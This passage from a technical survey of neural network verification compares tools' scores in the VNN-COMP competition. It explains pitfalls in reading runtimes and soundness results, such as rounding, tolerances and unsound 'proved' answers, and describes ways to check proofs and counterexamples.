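PyRAT, which combines zonotopes with branch and bound, came third with 1,814 points. Among the star-based tools, NNV scored 1,150, n2v 985 and nnenum 489. CORA scored 1,056. The gap varies greatly between benchmarks. The table's totals include both proofs and counterexamples.

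| Benchmark | Inputs | Problems | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | CORA | NNV | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 184 | 177 | 183 |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,047 | 897 | 899 | 841 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 45 | 62 | 62 |
| CORA's image networks | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 152 | 150 | 140 | 104 | 22 |
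| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 119 | – | 105 | – |

(A dash means that the tool did not enter or solved nothing.)

The star-based tools almost match the winner on networks with four or five inputs. They also do so on the aircraft-parts benchmark, where the robustness properties vary only 2 to 16 of the several hundred inputs. They fall behind on image networks. NNV's entry for CIFAR-100 also included a sampling method with only probabilistic guarantees, and the scores don't separate those answers from proofs.

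Bound propagation also has limits. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries for six networks trained to be easy to certify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. About 5% of the queries timed out overall, and 14% did on one of the networks.

The largest network in the 2026 competition was the image classifier VGG16, with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. Its 18 properties range from changes to one pixel to changes to all of them, so the parameter count is a poor guide to how hard they are. Tran, Bak and colleagues had already verified networks of this size with ImageStars in 2020, for small input sets. The next largest were image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems for these networks, while NNV found 11 counterexamples and no proofs.

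### How to read a timing

Published running times often compare things that differ in more than the method.

An average runtime can be misleading if it leaves out timeouts. In the 2026 test of NNV on property 3 of ACAS Xu, exact stars averaged 58.2 seconds, but this excludes the 9 of 20 problems that timed out. If each timeout counts as 900 seconds, the average rises to 437 seconds. The single star, which never timed out, then looks about 630 times faster than exact stars instead of 84 times.

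Speed comparisons also depend on how many cores each program used. Exact stars were 18.9 times faster than Reluplex in 2019, but they ran on 90 cores and Reluplex ran on one. VNN-COMP instead offers machines of equal cost. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and another has 32 and a GPU. This is fairer, although it favours methods that suit whichever hardware is cheap that year.

Another common problem is that authors reimplement the rival method they compare against, as with the Julia version of Reluplex that Zago and colleagues ran. A poor result may then reflect the reimplementation more than the method.

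Solvers that answer a single question can stop early, which gives them an advantage over methods that compute the whole reachable set. But computing the whole set can be faster when there are many questions about the same inputs, because the stored set can be reused. For property 3 in the 2020 tests, exact stars took 1,371 seconds and ReluVal took 416. If each new question took ReluVal as long as the first, and testing the stored stars took almost no time, exact stars would take less total time from the fourth question on.

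In short runs, startup can take longer than verification. In 2026, the competition measured startup times from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT, a testing and verification tool, and adjusted the time limits accordingly.

Rankings also don't show how well tools complement each other. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter of a Leiden thesis, measures each tool's marginal contribution, the extra problems a group of tools can solve when that tool is added. In the 2022 competition, two strong tools, nnenum and PeregriNN, each solved many problems that the other did not. Running two different tools can therefore solve more problems than running the better one for twice as long.

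### How results go wrong

The simplest mistake is to read "unknown" as "unsafe". The single star leaves the running example undecided, although the network is safe.

The opposite mistake is to read "no counterexample found" as "safe". SobolBox, another entrant in 2026, samples the network, searches nearby for extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if none of them violates it. Its developer says these answers are unsound. It still solved 157 ACAS Xu problems without a penalty, 115 of them with such answers. The competition accepts a claim of safety unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a good score does not show that a tool has proved anything.

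VNN-LIB, the standard format for properties, adds to the confusion. It describes the counterexample, so "sat" means the network violates the property and "unsat" means the property holds. Until 2026 the format had no standard parser, and each tool's parser accepted a slightly different syntax.

A program that runs out of memory has not proved the property, even if it found no violation before then. A script should count a property as proved only if the program finishes and reports that the property holds.

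Rounding errors are harder to notice. An LP solver accepts constraint violations below a small tolerance, often about 10⁻⁶. It can therefore report a maximum slightly below the true one, and the program may treat a barely active neuron as inactive. The solver may also wrongly report that a very thin piece is empty, in which case the search loses all the outputs of that piece. One remedy is to recompute the bound from the solver's constraint multipliers and round it outwards. This bound is valid even if the multipliers are inaccurate, as long as they are non-negative.

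PyRAT, like DeepZ, rounds outwards in every operation. Lemesle and colleagues note that outward rounding works only on CPUs and that users can turn it off for speed. PyRAT's developers chose a machine with a GPU for the 2026 competition, so some of its answers there probably lacked this protection.

In a vertex method, rounding can give a vertex the wrong sign, and the program may then create a false edge or miss a real one. A quick test of the incidence matrix can catch some errors, but not all. In d dimensions, every vertex lies on at least d facets and every facet has at least d vertices, so a matrix that breaks either rule is wrong.

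The network's own arithmetic also rounds, so a proof that assumes real numbers may not hold for the running program. Suppose an extra layer in the running example computes ReLU(y + 16,777,216) and then subtracts 16,777,216. With real numbers this changes nothing. But 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 16,777,216 are always even, so an output of 1.8 becomes 2. If x1 stays at or below 0.9, a verifier that assumes real numbers will correctly prove that the output never reaches 1.9, but the running program can output 2. Ordinary networks rarely have such weights.

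Published discrepancies of this kind mostly concern outputs very close to a limit. For example, Yang and colleagues say rounding caused a disagreement about whether 35 or 36 ACAS Xu networks are unsafe. A related problem arose in VNN-COMP, which before 2026 accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. In the running example, suppose outputs of at least 2.0001 are unsafe. The network is safe because y never exceeds 2, but a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs allows x1 = 1.0001, which gives y = 2.0002.

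The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the constraints exactly. An output that misses the unsafe region by at most 0.0001 still earns points, but the organisers don't use it to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

Even so, they recorded 94 incorrect results for the tool NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, and one each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. These counts include missing counterexamples, so they don't measure how often a tool falsely claimed safety. The newcomer Agate had 955 incorrect results, which its developer attributes in part to a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples.

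### Checks

The easiest way to check a computed set is to sample random inputs, run them through the network, and test whether each output lies in the set. For an exact analysis, each output must lie in at least one of the pieces. NNV has functions that draw samples from a star and test whether the star contains a given point.

Testing random inputs would have exposed the missing vertices in the method of Zago and colleagues. In the three-dimensional example, the piece with three positive inputs makes up an eighth of the input cube, and the computed set omits half of that piece. A random input therefore has at least a 1 in 16 chance of producing an output outside the set, and 100 samples would reveal the error with more than 99.8% probability.

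Random sampling can miss errors that affect few inputs. If n random samples all pass, then with 95% confidence, less than about 3/n of the inputs would fail, or about 0.04% for the 8,000 samples of Xiang and colleagues. Sampling every layer makes it easier to find the source of an error. ACT does this by comparing the values in sampled runs with its computed bounds, though it still had 10 incorrect results in 2026.

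The results of exact methods can also be checked on the input side. The linear regions must fill the input set without overlapping, so their volumes must add up to its volume. In the running example, the areas 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 add up to 4, the area of the square. A smaller total would mean that the program had lost a piece. Volumes are hard to compute in high dimensions, but one can instead test whether random inputs each fall into a stored region.

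To check a counterexample, it is enough to run its input through the original network, using the software that will run the network in practice, and check the input limits and the output without any tolerance. This also exposes false alarms caused by over-approximation.

A proof is harder to check than a counterexample, because it has no single input to replay. Some benchmarks help by testing the verifier on problems with known answers. SAT ReLU turns 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks. SoundnessBench includes properties with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find, so a tool that reports a proof of one of these properties has a bug.

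Comparing the results of two tools is useful if the tools work differently. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both use the library auto_LiRPA, so a bug in it could cause errors in both. A star-based tool and a bound-propagation tool are less likely to share an error. Both may still assume exact real arithmetic. To allow for rounding, one can prove a slightly stronger bound than required, such as y < 2.44 instead of y < 2.45. The margin has to exceed the combined rounding error of the verifier and the network.

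Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal for the competition is a stricter test that requires tools to output a proof for every property they declare safe. A small separate program could then check the proof, so users wouldn't need to trust the tool that produced it.
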